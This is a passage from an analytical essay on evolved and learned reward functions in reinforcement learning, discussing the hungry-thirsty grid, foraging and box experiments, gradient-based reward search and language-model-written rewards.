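The objection would be very strong if the experiment had compared the winner only with simple fitness-based rewards, but the search also covered the broader class of fitness-based rewards, which can give a hungry agent negative rewards. These can make the agent as optimistic as the winner does, yet they did worse. Optimism therefore accounts well for the gap between the simple class and the broader one, but a general penalty for hunger does not account for the gap between the broader class and the winner.

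A weaker version of the objection still stands. The winning function penalises a hungry agent five times as much when it is thirsty, which also makes it more optimistic about untried actions. The thirst penalty may therefore help partly by making thirsty agents explore more, and not only by making water attractive. Singh and colleagues did not vary the starting values, so their experiment cannot separate the two effects. One could test this by giving the agent a fitness-based reward and higher starting values for thirsty states.

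Other work on the same grid also suggests that the thirst penalty adds less than optimism does. Dabney and Barto, who used a different learning algorithm, chose two reward functions that they treat as strong benchmarks. One is the 2009 winner. The other, which they wrote by hand, gives 1.0 for becoming not hungry and −0.1 otherwise, and ignores thirst. In a note on Niekum, Barto and Spector (2010), *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search*, the editor of a genetic programming bibliography describes the gain from searching for a reward on this grid as statistically significant but apparently slight, and larger when lives are short or the environment changes.

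Booth and colleagues even found a case where the best reward function has no thirst penalty. They trained the agent for 400,000 steps, moving it to a new starting situation every 200 steps. With the discount factor at 0.99, the best of their 5,196 reward functions gave −0.05 whenever the agent was hungry and 0.5 whenever it was not, which is a fitness-based reward. Their list included a penalty of 0.05 but not one of exactly 0.04.

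This does not contradict the 2009 result, because the two experiments differ in several ways, including the length of training. An agent with more than five times as much experience has more time to learn the value of water from its meals, so it should need a built-in penalty for thirst less. But it does mean that the best thirst penalty depends on the kind of learner and the length of its life as well as on the grid, as we would expect from the definition of an optimal reward function.

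### What the search found and what the researchers supplied

Singh and colleagues write that two aspects of reward emerged in this experiment, one related to food and hunger and the other to water and thirst. Only the one related to thirst is a real discovery. The case for hunger is weak because they defined fitness as the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry, and they let the reward depend on hunger. Every sensible candidate rewards not being hungry, including the simplest fitness-based one. The search could have rejected this reward, but that was unlikely.

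Even there, the researchers built in a good deal. They gave the agent a sensor that detects without error whether it is thirsty, and they made thirst one of the two features the reward could depend on. The search only had to find the weight for thirst, which sets how much it should matter and in which direction. In their follow-up paper, Singh and colleagues say that choosing the features is part of defining the agent.

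Finding a weight for an existing feature is much easier than inventing the feature. If the agent had no thirst sensor, the search could penalise thirst only by building a substitute from what the agent can observe and remember, such as the number of steps since the last drink or whether the last attempt to eat at the food failed. Choosing four numbers cannot do that, and the reward functions in the search could not depend on the act of drinking or on the agent's position.

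Niekum (2010), in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, used the same grid but gave the search more freedom by evolving small programs that compute the reward. The search had to choose among variables and could combine them, instead of only setting a weight. In some runs he supplied the agent's position as well as hunger and thirst, and in others he added variables that were pure noise. The noise slowed the search only a little, so the search seems to have found which variables to ignore. But Niekum still supplied hunger and thirst as ready-made variables.

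The researchers also made water necessary, because thirst blocks eating in every arrangement and an agent that never drinks will soon stop eating. Singh and colleagues do not report a control experiment in which thirst has no effect on eating. In such a world, a thirst penalty would only draw the agent away from its food, so we would expect the best penalty to be zero or close to it. This control would have shown directly that the search responds to the usefulness of water, though the narrow peak at 0.04 already suggests this.

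Singh and colleagues can reply that the result was not settled in advance. The fitness function does not mention water. The candidates included functions that ignore thirst and functions that reward it, and nothing in the search favored either kind. It was also quite possible that no thirst penalty would help, since an agent can learn the value of water from its meals. Someone who guessed that a penalty would help would probably not have guessed its size. Singh and colleagues describe the winning function as a delicate balance between hunger and thirst, and the many candidates that kept their agents free of thirst but short of meals support this description.

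They also point out that, as they had predicted, the search captured the general usefulness of water and left the learner to find its location. This is weaker support because the reward could not depend on position, so it could not have stored a location.

It seems fair to call the thirst penalty emergent in a limited sense. The creatures were supplied with a thirst signal, and selection for eating alone gave it a negative weight. Nobody had set the size of that weight by hand, and it increased the number of meals. The experiment does not show how a creature without any sense of thirst could come to have one. It also does not show that the penalty works like thirst in an animal, whose body tracks how much water it lacks, while thirst on the grid is either on or off.

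In the water experiment, the useful event is always one step in a cycle that soon leads to food. In one condition of Singh and colleagues' second experiment, which uses boxes, the rewarded activity cannot produce any food for the first half of the agent's life.

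## Play, exploration and the limits of the agent

The box experiment by Singh and colleagues uses the same 36-square grid as the water experiment, with boxes in two randomly chosen corners in place of the food and water. A closed box holds food. When the agent opens it, the box stays half-open for one time step, then opens fully, and the food escapes. The agent can eat the food only during that half-open step. An open box closes with probability 0.1 on each step and then holds food again. Each meal adds one to fitness and stops hunger for one step.

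The agent senses its position, whether it is hungry, the state of both boxes and whether there is food on its square. The reward can depend on hunger and the boxes, but not on position. Only seven combinations of hunger and box states can occur, and Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 ways of assigning each a reward between −1 and 1.

### Boxes with nothing in them

Singh and colleagues ran the search under two conditions. In the constant condition, an agent lived for 10,000 steps and closed boxes always held food. In the step condition, it lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000, so it could not gain fitness in the first half of its life. They present this as an extreme version of a period of development in which an animal can play before it has to feed itself.

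The best reward functions, which Singh and colleagues printed in full in 2010, were these:

| State | Constant condition | Step condition |
|---|---|---|
| Just eaten, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Just eaten, other box closed | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, the other open | 0.2 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, the other closed | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both boxes open | −0.01 | −0.05 |
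| Hungry, one box open, the other closed | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, both boxes closed | −0.02 | −0.05 |

Both functions give a hungry agent more reward when a box is half-open than at other times, and a box is half-open only if the agent has just opened it. A fitness-based reward cannot give this extra reward. The best fitness-based reward was 0.7 after a meal and −0.005 otherwise in the constant condition, and 0.5 and −0.01 in the step condition. Agents with these rewards ate less over their lives in both conditions.

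In the step condition, an agent with the fitness-based reward receives −0.01 on every step of the first half of its life. The value of every action therefore drifts towards −0.01 / (1 − 0.99) = −1, so the agent has no reason to prefer one action to another except that it has tried some less often. When food appears, it has to learn from scratch that opening a box leads to a meal.

With the winning reward function, the agent receives a reward of −0.01 instead of −0.05 for a step when it opens a box. This difference of 0.04 spreads back through the agent's value estimates just as the value of a meal would. By step 10,000 the agent has learned where the boxes are and how to reach and open them, so it only has to learn to eat. It should learn this quickly, because it senses food on its own square. A box with food in it is therefore a new state, and the untried actions there have higher estimated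 values than the familiar ones elsewhere.

The growth of fitness over time fits this explanation. Agents with the winning function ate at a nearly constant rate from step 10,000, while those with the fitness-based function started slowly and sped up.

A shaping bonus would be a poor substitute here because its effect fades with experience. Singh and colleagues point out that it would help only if it lasted through 10,000 steps without food.

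The reward for opening boxes was larger in the constant condition, where it raised the agent's reward by 0.12 to 0.25, depending on the other box. Singh and colleagues do not discuss this. It is possibly because a small difference is enough when nothing else in the first half of life brings any reward, whereas an agent that can eat from the start gains from finding the boxes as fast as possible.

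The winning functions also give more reward for a meal when the other box is open. The other box is usually open because the agent has just been there, so this encourages the agent to go back and forth and eat from both. Singh and colleagues set the closing rate to make this the better strategy in most of the arrangements. An open box takes 10 steps to close on average, which is longer than the average walk between boxes. Agents with the fitness-based reward mostly waited beside one box. Agents with some of the losing reward functions kept both boxes open even more of the time than the winner's agents did, but they did not take the extra step to eat.

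"Play" is a generous name for this behaviour. The search over reward functions could prepare agents for food that had not yet appeared because the food appeared in every life, at the same age and in the same kind of place. The agent also gets the same reward for one particular event no matter how often it has happened. Curiosity in animals usually fades as things become familiar, and so does the reward in Singh and colleagues' next experiment.

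### A worm the agent cannot see

The foraging experiment in the 2010 paper uses a 3 × 3 grid. Walls divide it into three corridors with dead ends on the right. A worm sits at the end of one corridor, and once the agent eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two. The agent sees the worm only when they are on the same square. Fitness is the number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps.

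This agent builds a model of its world instead of using Q-learning. It counts how often each action in each state led to each next state, and uses the resulting model to plan its best course at every step. The model is built as if the agent's current observation were the whole state of the world, which is false here because the agent's past visits also carry information about where the worm can't be.

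The reward was a weighted sum of two features. The satiation feature is 1 when the agent has just eaten and 0 otherwise. The recency feature is 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same state. It is 0.5 for an action last taken two steps ago and 0.95 for one last taken 20 steps ago. The results, averaged over 200 lives, were:

| Reward | Weight on satiation | Weight on recency | Worms eaten |
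|---|---|---|---|
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |
| None (the agent acts at random) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Fitness-based | 1 | 0 | 1.09 |

An agent rewarded only for eating therefore ate far less than one that moved at random. It gets stuck as follows:

1. At the start the agent has never eaten, and its model assumes that an untried action changes nothing. No plan leads to any reward, so all actions look equal and the agent chooses among them at random.
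2. Eventually it comes across the worm and happens to eat it. The model now contains a route to food: enter this corridor end, find a worm, eat.
3. The next worm appears in another corridor, where the agent has never met food.
4. The agent goes back to where it ate and finds nothing. The model treats finding a worm there as a matter of chance, so an empty visit lowers the estimated chance, say from one in five to one in six, but never to zero.
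5. Even a tiny chance is better than none, and the model gives the other corridors none. The agent keeps stepping out of the same corridor end and back in. No worm can appear there until it has eaten one somewhere else.

Singh and colleagues say that the model "hallucinates" food. Living longer does not solve this problem. When Sorg and colleagues ran the same test for 200,000 steps, agents with the fitness-based reward still ate fewer than two worms each on average.

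The winning reward makes it unattractive for the agent to return to the place where its model wrongly predicts food, but does not correct the model. An agent that shuttles between two squares repeats each action every second step and earns about 0.49 per step from the recency feature, whereas an action it has not taken for 20 steps earns about 0.94. The difference is roughly three times the 0.147 it would get for a meal, so the agent moves on and searches the corridors one after another. It still needs some reward for eating, because otherwise it would eat a worm only when eating was the action it had gone longest without taking.

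The agent with the best reward got about 376 times as many worms as the agent with the fitness-based reward, mostly because the latter did so badly. The comparison with random action is more informative, and the best reward led to nearly seven times as many worms. In the longer test, the agent with the best reward got about two thirds as many worms as an agent that kept track of which corridors it had already checked. Part of this gap probably comes from the feature itself, which also rewards the agent for bumping into a wall it has not bumped into lately.

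Most reinforcement learning programs explore early in training and then stop. Here exploration has to last for life, because each meal moves the food.

### How far ahead the agent can plan

In another experiment on the same grid, Sorg and colleagues let the agent see the worm and limited how far ahead it could plan, from 0 to 9 steps. They used the same two features and searched for the best weights for each depth.

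If the worm is beyond the agent's planning depth, the fitness-based reward gives the agent no basis for choosing between actions, so it wanders at random until it is close enough. A reward based on recency makes it search in an orderly way instead. At some planning depths, an agent with the best reward ate at least as much as one that planned two steps further with the fitness-based reward.

The gain vanished at planning depth 0, where the agent does not use its reward, and at depths of 8 or more, where the fitness-based reward already leads to the best behaviour. This is the clearest evidence in these experiments that which reward is useful depends on the agent's limits, because only the planning depth changed.

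### Places the agent models badly

In two further worlds, the agent can plan any distance ahead and always see the worm, but one part of each world does not fit its model. In the Dark Room, the worm alternates between the two right-hand corners of the grid, and the centre contains an unlit room of two squares. The agent cannot tell these squares apart, so its model treats them as one place. With the fitness-based reward, the agent keeps entering and leaving the room on the same side because its model predicts that it will sometimes come out on the other.

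In the Windy world, a fan in the bottom middle square blows away from the worm, and the agent's moves from that square fail 95 percent of the time. The model assumes that the agent's movement does not depend on where the worm is, so it cannot represent the wind. With the fitness-based reward, the agent tries to push past the fan even though walking around it would be quicker.

Sorg and colleagues gave the search three features: satiation, model error and novelty. Model error is a running average of the difference between the model's predicted probabilities and what happens. Moves in both worlds fail at random about a tenth of the time, but these failures average out, so the feature stays near zero where the predicted probabilities are accurate and rises where they are wrong. Novelty is high for actions the agent has seldom tried and shrinks permanently with experience.

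| Reward (weights on satiation, model error, novelty) | Dark Room, worms per 1,000 steps | Windy, worms per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None (random action) | 4.4 | 1.8 |
| Fitness-based (1, 0, 0) | 13.8 | 33.5 |
| Best for Dark Room (0.267, −0.963, 0.047) | 89.5 | 78.2 |
| Best for Windy (0.219, −0.975, 0.048) | 89.6 | 80.6 |
| Rounded (0.25, −1, 0.05) | 89.6 | 80.1 |
| Best possible while avoiding the problem squares | 90.3 | 82.6 |

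The best rewards in both worlds strongly penalise model error, so the agent takes a longer route through squares where its plans work. Sorg compares this penalty to anxiety. The agent also gets a small reward for novelty because every agent begins with a bad model of everything, and a penalty for model error alone could keep it from ever learning a better one.

The best weights for one world worked almost as well in the other, and so did the rounded weights. The exact balance therefore mattered less than it did for thirst, where fitness fell quickly on both sides of the best penalty. The transfer is modest evidence of generality, because both worlds used the same agent and in both the remedy was to avoid a small area near the middle.

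Sorg and colleagues also used Acrobot, a standard problem in reinforcement learning, because they wanted a test they had not built themselves. The agent applies force at the joint between the two links of a hanging arm to swing its tip above a line. Fitness was the number of steps needed to do this 50 times, with fewer being better. The agent used Q-learning and, because the arm moves continuously, stored its estimates in overlapping bins that group similar positions together.

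The usual reward is −1 for every step. The search could add a reward for the height of the tip, h, which runs from −1 to 1, with the line at 0.5. The best function was about −0.1 + h for every bin size. It beat the usual reward for every bin size except the coarsest, where the stored estimates were too crude for the height reward to help.

This reward is positive whenever the tip is above 0.1, so an arm with a motor strong enough to hold its tip between 0.1 and 0.5 could collect reward indefinitely without finishing the task. The arm in Acrobot is too weak to do this and has to swing, and in practice the reward helped.

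### The cost of finding the reward

All these comparisons leave out the computing time that the search takes. In *Strong Mitigation*, Bratman, Singh and colleagues (2012) asked whether an agent with a fixed amount of time per decision should spend some of it improving its own reward. Their agent has an inner part that plans using the current reward and an outer part that adjusts the reward according to the fitness it observes.

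In a small foraging world, whether it helped to learn a reward depended on how much time agents had for each decision. Below about 0.22 milliseconds per decision, agents did better if they planned less deeply and used the time they saved to learn a reward. Above that, they did better if they used all their time for planning, and an agent that planned 11 steps ahead with the fitness-based reward acted optimally. This matches the pattern in the test of planning depth, except that here the time taken by planning was counted.

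Learning a reward also helped in the board game Othello, where the features were which side held each of the 64 squares. Agents that learned a reward could take nearly twice as long per move as conventional agents with the same planning settings, but they still played better when both were given equal time. Evolution does not face quite the same trade-off, because it searches across generations and does not use up an animal's own time to think.

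### Are intrinsic and extrinsic reward different in kind?

Singh and colleagues use the boxes and the worm to argue that intrinsic and extrinsic reward lie on one continuum. A single search that scored candidates by meals alone produced rewards for both eating and opening boxes. The agent learns from both kinds of reward in the same way, and Singh and colleagues conclude that "no hard and fast features" separate the two.

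Singh and colleagues also offer an explanation of why typical intrinsic rewards, such as those for novelty or surprise, depend so much on what happens inside the animal. A built-in reward can use anything that stays the same from one life to the next. The location of the food changes, but all the agents have the same kind of memory and build the same kind of model, so features such as recency are available in every environment. Singh and colleagues do not define intrinsic reward by its dependence on internal states, since the reward for food also depends on one, hunger.

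The experiments are good evidence that both sorts of reward can originate in one selection process. They are weaker evidence that the two do not differ in kind, because the design could not represent such a difference. Each candidate in the box experiment is a list of seven numbers, with no way to mark some of them as belonging to a separate system. A psychologist who believes that curiosity and hunger work through different mechanisms in the brain could therefore accept every result.

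An activity's place on the continuum also varies with the conditions. Opening a box is close to the extrinsic end in the constant condition but, early in life, close to the intrinsic end in the step condition. This is no problem for explaining why rewards evolve, but it makes the continuum awkward for classifying motives.

### Who chose the features?

People chose the features in these experiments, knowing what was wrong with each agent, and the searches set the weights. The foraging agent could not remember which corridors it had checked, so they gave it a feature that measures how long ago it did things. The Dark Room agent had a model that failed in one place, so they gave it a feature that measures model failure. In the foraging experiment, only the ratio and signs of the two weights mattered, so the search had little to determine beyond those.

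Sorg and colleagues write that they picked features for their potential to overcome each limit, and Sorg attributes them to intuition in his thesis. Bratman and colleagues describe their simpler worlds as "crafted to illustrate" the link between limits and rewards.

This seems to me the most serious weakness of the experiments as a model of evolution. They show that a helpful reward exists for each of the agent's limits, but not whether a search without such hints would find it.

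The search could at least have rejected the features it was given by setting their weights to zero or reversing their signs, but it did not. Other researchers had already used a height-based reward in Acrobot, so that feature was not invented to suit the agent. Sorg later mathematically derived a reward for visiting parts of the world the agent is still uncertain about. This reward provably makes a certain kind of limited planner explore efficiently. The derivation answers the complaint that the features are guesswork, although a person still had to do it.

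Metoyer's 2026 experiment gives some idea of how much the choice of features matters. On a puzzle not used in the search, the searched reward, which used generic events such as picking up any object, solved the task in 4 of 20 runs. A reward that Metoyer designed by hand, which counted only exploration, picking up a key and opening the initially locked door, solved it in all 20. On a different puzzle, where the hand-designed reward also had to use generic events, its average success was 0.07, against 0.35 for the searched reward. The comparison is confounded because the search had trained on that second puzzle and the hand-designed reward also differed in how its needs built up again over time.

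A more direct reply is to leave out the hand-made features. Zheng, Oh and colleagues did this in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2019), noting that the 2009 search had found only simple rewards, such as a preference for certain objects. Their reward function was a recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from step to step. They gave it the agent's whole history of states, actions and task rewards, and adjusted it over many lifetimes to increase the task reward that agents collected in a lifetime. In one test, the agent had to find an invisible goal that stayed in one place for a lifetime of 200 attempts and moved between lifetimes. The network learned to reward agents for exploring places they were uncertain about, and then for using what they had found. It was given no feature for recency or novelty, although it could work one out from the history.

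## Other search methods and other learners

Singh and colleagues could test every reward function on their list because each one consisted of only a few numbers. Most of their agents also kept a separate estimate for every state and action, which is practical only in a small world. Other researchers have replaced the exhaustive search with one that skips most candidates, the separate estimates with a neural network, or both. The rewards that work best still tend to differ in form from the objective, but few resemble thirst.

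### Programs that compute the reward

Genetic programming searches over computer programs. It starts with random programs, scores them, and makes new ones by altering and recombining those that score well. On the hungry-thirsty grid, Niekum scored each reward program by how many meals its agents ate in a sample of environments.

When the programs could use only hunger and thirst, the best one led to more meals than the 2009 winner. Niekum attributes this to the exhaustive search allowing only certain values, while a program could return any number. When the programs could also use the agent's position, the best one did slightly better still, after trailing for about ten generations.

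Position helped even though food and water move from one life to the next, perhaps because they are always in corners. A reward could, for example, discourage agents from lingering in the middle. Niekum plots fitness without printing the programs, so this is a guess, and the size of any thirst penalty in them is also unknown.

Niekum wanted a reward that defines a new problem, easier than the original but with a closely related solution. A shaping bonus, by contrast, leaves the original problem in place. Niekum and colleagues suggest that such a search might be especially useful when environments differ between lives, as well as when lives are short or environments change. This agrees with the theory, because in all three cases learning takes up a larger part of the agent's life. *Evolution of reward functions for reinforcement learning* (Niekum, Spector and Barto, 2011) restates the case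 for the method and refers to the 2010 paper for results.

### Following the gradient of fitness

Exhaustive search and genetic programming use only each candidate's final score. A gradient method also estimates how a small change in each part of the reward would affect fitness, then adjusts the reward to raise fitness.

After each life, Dabney and Barto's program adjusts the reward function by tracing the effects of each reward through a record of that life, from the last step to the first. Each reward changes the agent's value estimates, which change its later choices and so its number of meals. On the hungry-thirsty grid, the program started from random negative rewards and needed a little over 100 rounds, which took minutes. The resulting function was almost as good as the 2009 winner, but they do not report whether it penalised thirst.

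In the box world, 30 rounds of search produced a reward function that slightly beat the best one from exhaustive search. Across 30 test environments, agents ate 13,833 meals with the new function, 13,374 with the best function from exhaustive search and 11,847 with a simple fitness-based one. The new function worked very well for some arrangements of the boxes, but in others the agents failed to learn. Dabney and Barto scored each function by total meals, so fast learning in the good arrangements made up for failure in the bad ones.

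If an agent never eats, small changes to its reward make no measurable difference, so gradient methods have no gradient to follow. This weakness matters particularly for thirst. It occurred often enough on the hungry-thirsty grid that Dabney and Barto added random steps for lives in which the agent never ate. They also found that the search could get stuck at rewards that no small change would improve, and that this happened more often in more complex worlds.

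Their simplest test shows why a good value function can make a bad reward function. In a three-room world with one fixed goal, they computed the optimal value of every state and action and gave agents these values as rewards. The agents did no better than agents with random negative rewards. They spent most of their time at a square that was not the goal, probably because a loop of nearby squares rewarded them on every step. An agent that stays at the water because it dislikes thirst too much makes a similar mistake. A step towards food can also have a high value without being safe to reward every time. The three-room agents did very well when they instead received the fitness-based reward plus a shaping bonus built from the same values.

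### A gradient method step by step

Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, moved the search inside a single life. Their agent plans with a model of its world, and its reward is a weighted sum of features. The designer's objective is a separate number, such as 1 for each worm eaten. At each time step, the agent does the following:

1. It plans d steps ahead using its current reward weights. This gives each action a score, Q(a), which is the discounted reward it expects from the best plan that begins with that action.
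2. It chooses an action at random, with probabilities proportional to e raised to the power τQ(a). A larger τ makes it favour the highest score more strongly.
3. For each reward weight, it calculates how much a small increase would have changed the logarithm of the probability of the action it chose.
4. It multiplies a running record, z, by a number β between 0 and 1, and adds the result of step 3.
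5. It receives the objective reward r for this step and adds αrz to the weights, where α sets the size of the change.

Step 3 is simpler than it sounds. Because the reward is a weighted sum, raising one weight slightly changes an action's score in proportion to how much of that feature the plan will collect. Write φ(a) for this discounted total and μ(b) for the probability of choosing action b. The result of step 3 is then

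τ [φ(a) − Σ μ(b) φ(b)]

where the sum runs over all the actions. Suppose that τ is 1 and that the agent has two equally likely actions. The plan for one collects 2 units of novelty, and the plan for the other collects none. If the agent chooses the first, the novelty entry in z rises by 1. If it then eats a worm ten steps later and β is 0.9, about 0.35 of that 1 is left, so this choice raises the weight on novelty by 0.35α. Had the agent chosen the second action and eaten ten steps later, the weight would have fallen by the same amount. The weight therefore rises only if meals follow the novel choice more often.

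Sorg and colleagues proved that under certain conditions the weights converge, typically to a local optimum. Unlike an animal under natural selection, this agent receives the objective during its life, but it plans using only the adjustable reward.

They tested the method in the 3 × 3 foraging world with a visible worm, starting each agent with the objective as its reward. Agents that planned six steps ahead gained nothing from changing it, since their plans could always reach the worm. At every smaller depth, agents that adapted their reward ate significantly more than those that kept the objective. This even held at depth 0, which here means that the agent considers the reward for its next action but nothing later. (In the earlier test of planning depth, agents at depth 0 did not use their reward at all.)

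How much the agents gained depended on what the reward could use. When the reward was a table with a separate number for every observation and action, agents approached the best possible performance at every planning depth. Another version of the reward used only the objective, a constant and two measures of recency. Agents that planned three to five steps ahead reached the best performance sooner with this version than with the table, but agents that planned fewer steps ahead never reached it.

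The success of the table says little about motives. At depth 0 an action's score is just its reward, so the table is a policy under another name. Sorg and colleagues prove that this is also possible for agents that plan without limit. To make such an agent arrive at any desired scores C(o, a) for action a after observation o, one can set its reward to

R(o, a) = C(o, a) − γ Σ T(o′ | o, a) max C(o′, b)

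where T is the agent's model, the sum runs over possible next observations o′, and the maximum runs over the next actions b. This works even if the model is wrong. Sorg and colleagues gave agents a model that left out the walls between the corridors, and with the table as their reward, agents of all depths eventually performed as well as possible. They needed more than ten times as long as agents that learned a correct model, and the agent that ignored the model learned fastest.

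A flexible enough reward function can therefore correct almost any fault in a planner, but it may do so by storing instructions for individual squares. The thirst penalty is more informative because it came from a search in which the reward could not depend on position.

### Evolved rewards in simulated creatures and robots

In *Evolving A Sense Of Valency*, written five years before the grid-world study, Damoulas (2004) asked how a creature comes to treat the effects of its actions as good or bad. He argued that pain does not explain this, because hitting our heads on cave walls would feel pleasant if it had helped our ancestors survive.

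Damoulas gave simulated agents one or two internal drives and actions that changed those drives. He used a genetic algorithm, which breeds lists of numbers much as genetic programming breeds programs. In one model, the algorithm evolved a table of rewards for a Q-learning agent. In another, it evolved a neural network that computed the reward. In a third, it evolved the values of actions directly, and the agent did not learn.

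All three models came to value actions correctly in a stable environment. When the effects of the actions flipped at intervals, only the two models with learning adapted. Damoulas attributes this to separating what an agent inherits from what it becomes. An agent that inherits a liking for certain effects can relearn which action produces them, while one that inherits a liking for the action itself keeps that liking even after the effects change. Singh and colleagues proposed the same division of labour between the search and the learner.

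The rewards that evolved depended strongly on the fitness function and on the discount factor, γ, which sets how much of a later reward's value reaches an earlier action. A drink ten steps before a meal would get about 90 percent of the meal's value with γ at 0.99, but only about 0.1 percent with γ at 0.5. A learner with a low γ therefore needs a reward much closer to the useful action, so the same need could produce a strong built-in reward in one species and almost none in another.

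Damoulas gave these agents their drives, and evolution only set how rewarding changes in those drives were. The result is therefore no stronger than the one for thirst on the grid.

In *Finding intrinsic rewards by embodied evolution and constrained reinforcement learning*, Uchibe and Doya (2008) used small wheeled robots that had to avoid collisions, recharge from battery packs and exchange software with one another. The robots evolved rewards for the sight of battery packs and of other robots, which led them to approach both. The battery reward is fairly close to an appetite, since seeing a battery pack adds no energy. In *Co-evolution of Shaping Rewards and Meta-Parameters in Reinforcement Learning*, published the same year, Elfwing, Uchibe and colleagues evolved the learner's parameters together with the reward.

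Niekum points out that Uchibe and Doya explored only shaping rewards, which an agent can "learn away". To the extent that such rewards cancel out over an agent's life, these studies show that evolution can find rewards that speed up learning, but they are weaker evidence that it produces lasting new goals.

### Rewards computed by neural networks

A neural network can compute rewards for video-game images, which are too numerous to list in a table. In *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (2018), Zheng, Oh and Singh trained such a network alongside the agent's policy. The policy learned from the game score plus a small multiple of the network's output, while the network learned from the game score alone.

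This requires a meta-gradient, which is a gradient taken through the learning process itself. Let η stand for the settings of the reward network, θ′ for the settings of the policy after its latest update, and J for the expected score. By the chain rule,

∇J with respect to η = (∇J with respect to θ′) × (∇θ′ with respect to η)

The last factor measures how a slightly different reward would have changed the policy update, and the one before it measures how that change would have affected the score.

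The added reward improved results on all 15 Atari games that Zheng and colleagues tried, and by more than ten percent on nine. The comparison somewhat favors the added reward, because they chose the best of 24 settings for each game and left the ordinary agent at its default settings. They didn't do this tuning in a second test on five simulated bodies, where the task reward arrived only every 20 steps. There the added reward improved results on four bodies and worsened them on the fifth, a four-legged "ant".

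Zheng and colleagues also trained the policy on the network's output alone, without the task reward. Compared with training on both rewards, the results were similar for three bodies, worse for one and better for one. The network had evidently learned to reward doing the task. We know less about what else it rewarded. Its output depended on the situation and not only on the action, but the paper does not identify anything like a drive.

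That method accounted for the effect of only one policy update. In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, Zheng and colleagues instead trained the reward network to increase task reward over a whole lifetime, and agents learned from the network's output alone. A lifetime can involve thousands of updates, too many to trace, so they traced a limited number and trained a second network to estimate the task reward remaining in the lifetime.

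One of their worlds contains three objects, A, B and C. At the start of each life, A gets a value between −1 and 1, B between −0.5 and 0, and C between 0 and 0.5. The learned reward discouraged agents from ever visiting B. It led them to try A and C in the first few attempts and then keep returning to whichever was better.

In another world the objects are boxes, and the agent has to pick up a key before it can open one. Agents that learned from the task reward never learned to open a box, while agents with the learned reward did almost as well as possible. Like water on the hungry-thirsty grid, the key is worth nothing in itself but is necessary in every life. The search had no ready-made weight for keys, so this is a stronger case of discovery than the thirst penalty. It is less like a drive, however, because one key is enough for each attempt and the need does not return until the next.

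In a third world, the values of A and C switched every 250 attempts. A few attempts before each switch, the learned reward for the agent's habitual choice turned negative. The agent then varied its choices more and adapted quickly when the switch came. As with the empty boxes, the search produced a reward that prepared agents for a change that came at the same point in every life.

In the three-object world, the agent's policy has no memory of which objects it has tried. The reward network does, and it did much worse without access to the agent's history. Its rewards can therefore reflect knowledge learned within one life, such as that A turned out better than C this time. On the grid, the value function held that kind of knowledge, so the reward function corresponds much less closely to primary reward here. The network inherits something closer to a rule for producing rewards from experience.

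Zheng and colleagues then gave the finished reward function for the three-object world to new kinds of agents. Some had reversed controls, some could also move diagonally, and some used Q-learning instead of the algorithm from the search. All learned from it successfully. The reward function rewards changes in the agent's situation, so it does not matter which action or learning rule produces them.

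Inherited policies did badly when the controls were reversed. But when the controls were unchanged, a policy network that carried its learning in memory did better than the learned reward, because it could already move around the grid at birth. A reward takes longer to affect behaviour, but it still works after more changes to the agent. This is consistent with the optimal reward depending on the learner, since the transferred reward helped the Q-learning agents but nobody searched for the best reward for them.

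### Schedules and code in 2026

Evolution can also search for when in training different rewards should matter. Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba (2026), in *Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, added three rewards to the task reward: one for causing any change ("agency"), one for rarely visited states ("novelty") and one for being near the goal ("reactivity"). He based them, in that order, on stages of human development from newborn to adolescent. Each schedule consisted of 15 numbers, which set the weights of these three rewards at five points in training.

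Four evolutionary algorithms searched for schedules on two puzzles with keys and doors. Fitness was the agent's average task reward after training. Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba then trained ten agents with each winning schedule:

| Search algorithm | DoorKey puzzle | KeyCorridor puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| None (task reward only) | 0.668 | 0.871 |
| CMA-ES | 0.714 | 0.902 |
| xNES | 0.672 | 0.755 |
| DE | 0.730 | 0.266 |
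| L-SHADE | 0.744 | 0.266 |

Novelty had the largest weight at the start of every winning schedule, and none followed the human order. This is weaker evidence than eight searches would suggest. In the KeyCorridor puzzle, no algorithm improved on the best schedule from its random first generation, and the four searches ended with only two distinct patterns. In the DoorKey puzzle, scores varied a lot between agents, and Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba did not test the differences for significance.

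The schedules he wrote by hand did much worse. Agents that followed the human order scored zero on both puzzles, as did agents with equal weights throughout. They may have had too little reason to finish, because two of the added rewards are available on every step until the puzzle ends. That would be a conflict in outcome, which selection by task reward would usually remove.

None of the three rewards is a drive like hunger or thirst, because none responds to a deficit. The search also could not create new rewards or weaken the task reward.

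Language models allow a much wider search because they can write reward functions as code. In *R2E*, Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026) give a language model a description of a robot task and the code of its environment. They train an agent on each reward function the model writes and keep the five functions whose agents perform best. In later prompts, they ask for unusual ideas, small changes that make training more stable, or a combination of two good functions. Each round produces 16 candidates. As on the grid, the agent never receives the score used to select the functions.

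Chang and colleagues tested evolved rewards on six simulated robot tasks, scaling the results so that a reward given only for success scores 0 and the environment designers' reward scores 1. The evolved rewards averaged 2.49, compared with 1.46 for an earlier system called Eureka. Much of this average comes from one task, opening a cabinet, where the evolved reward scored about eight times as high as the designers'. Without that task the average would be about 1.36, still clearly above the designers' score.

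These rewards differ from the objective in form, for example by including terms for smooth movement. But such terms are weak evidence of what unguided selection favours. The language model starts with the task description and was presumably trained on many engineers' reward functions, so it may have reused their ideas. The robots in these tasks also don't need food, water or rest, so a drive such as hunger would have given them no advantage.

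### When evolution can do without reward

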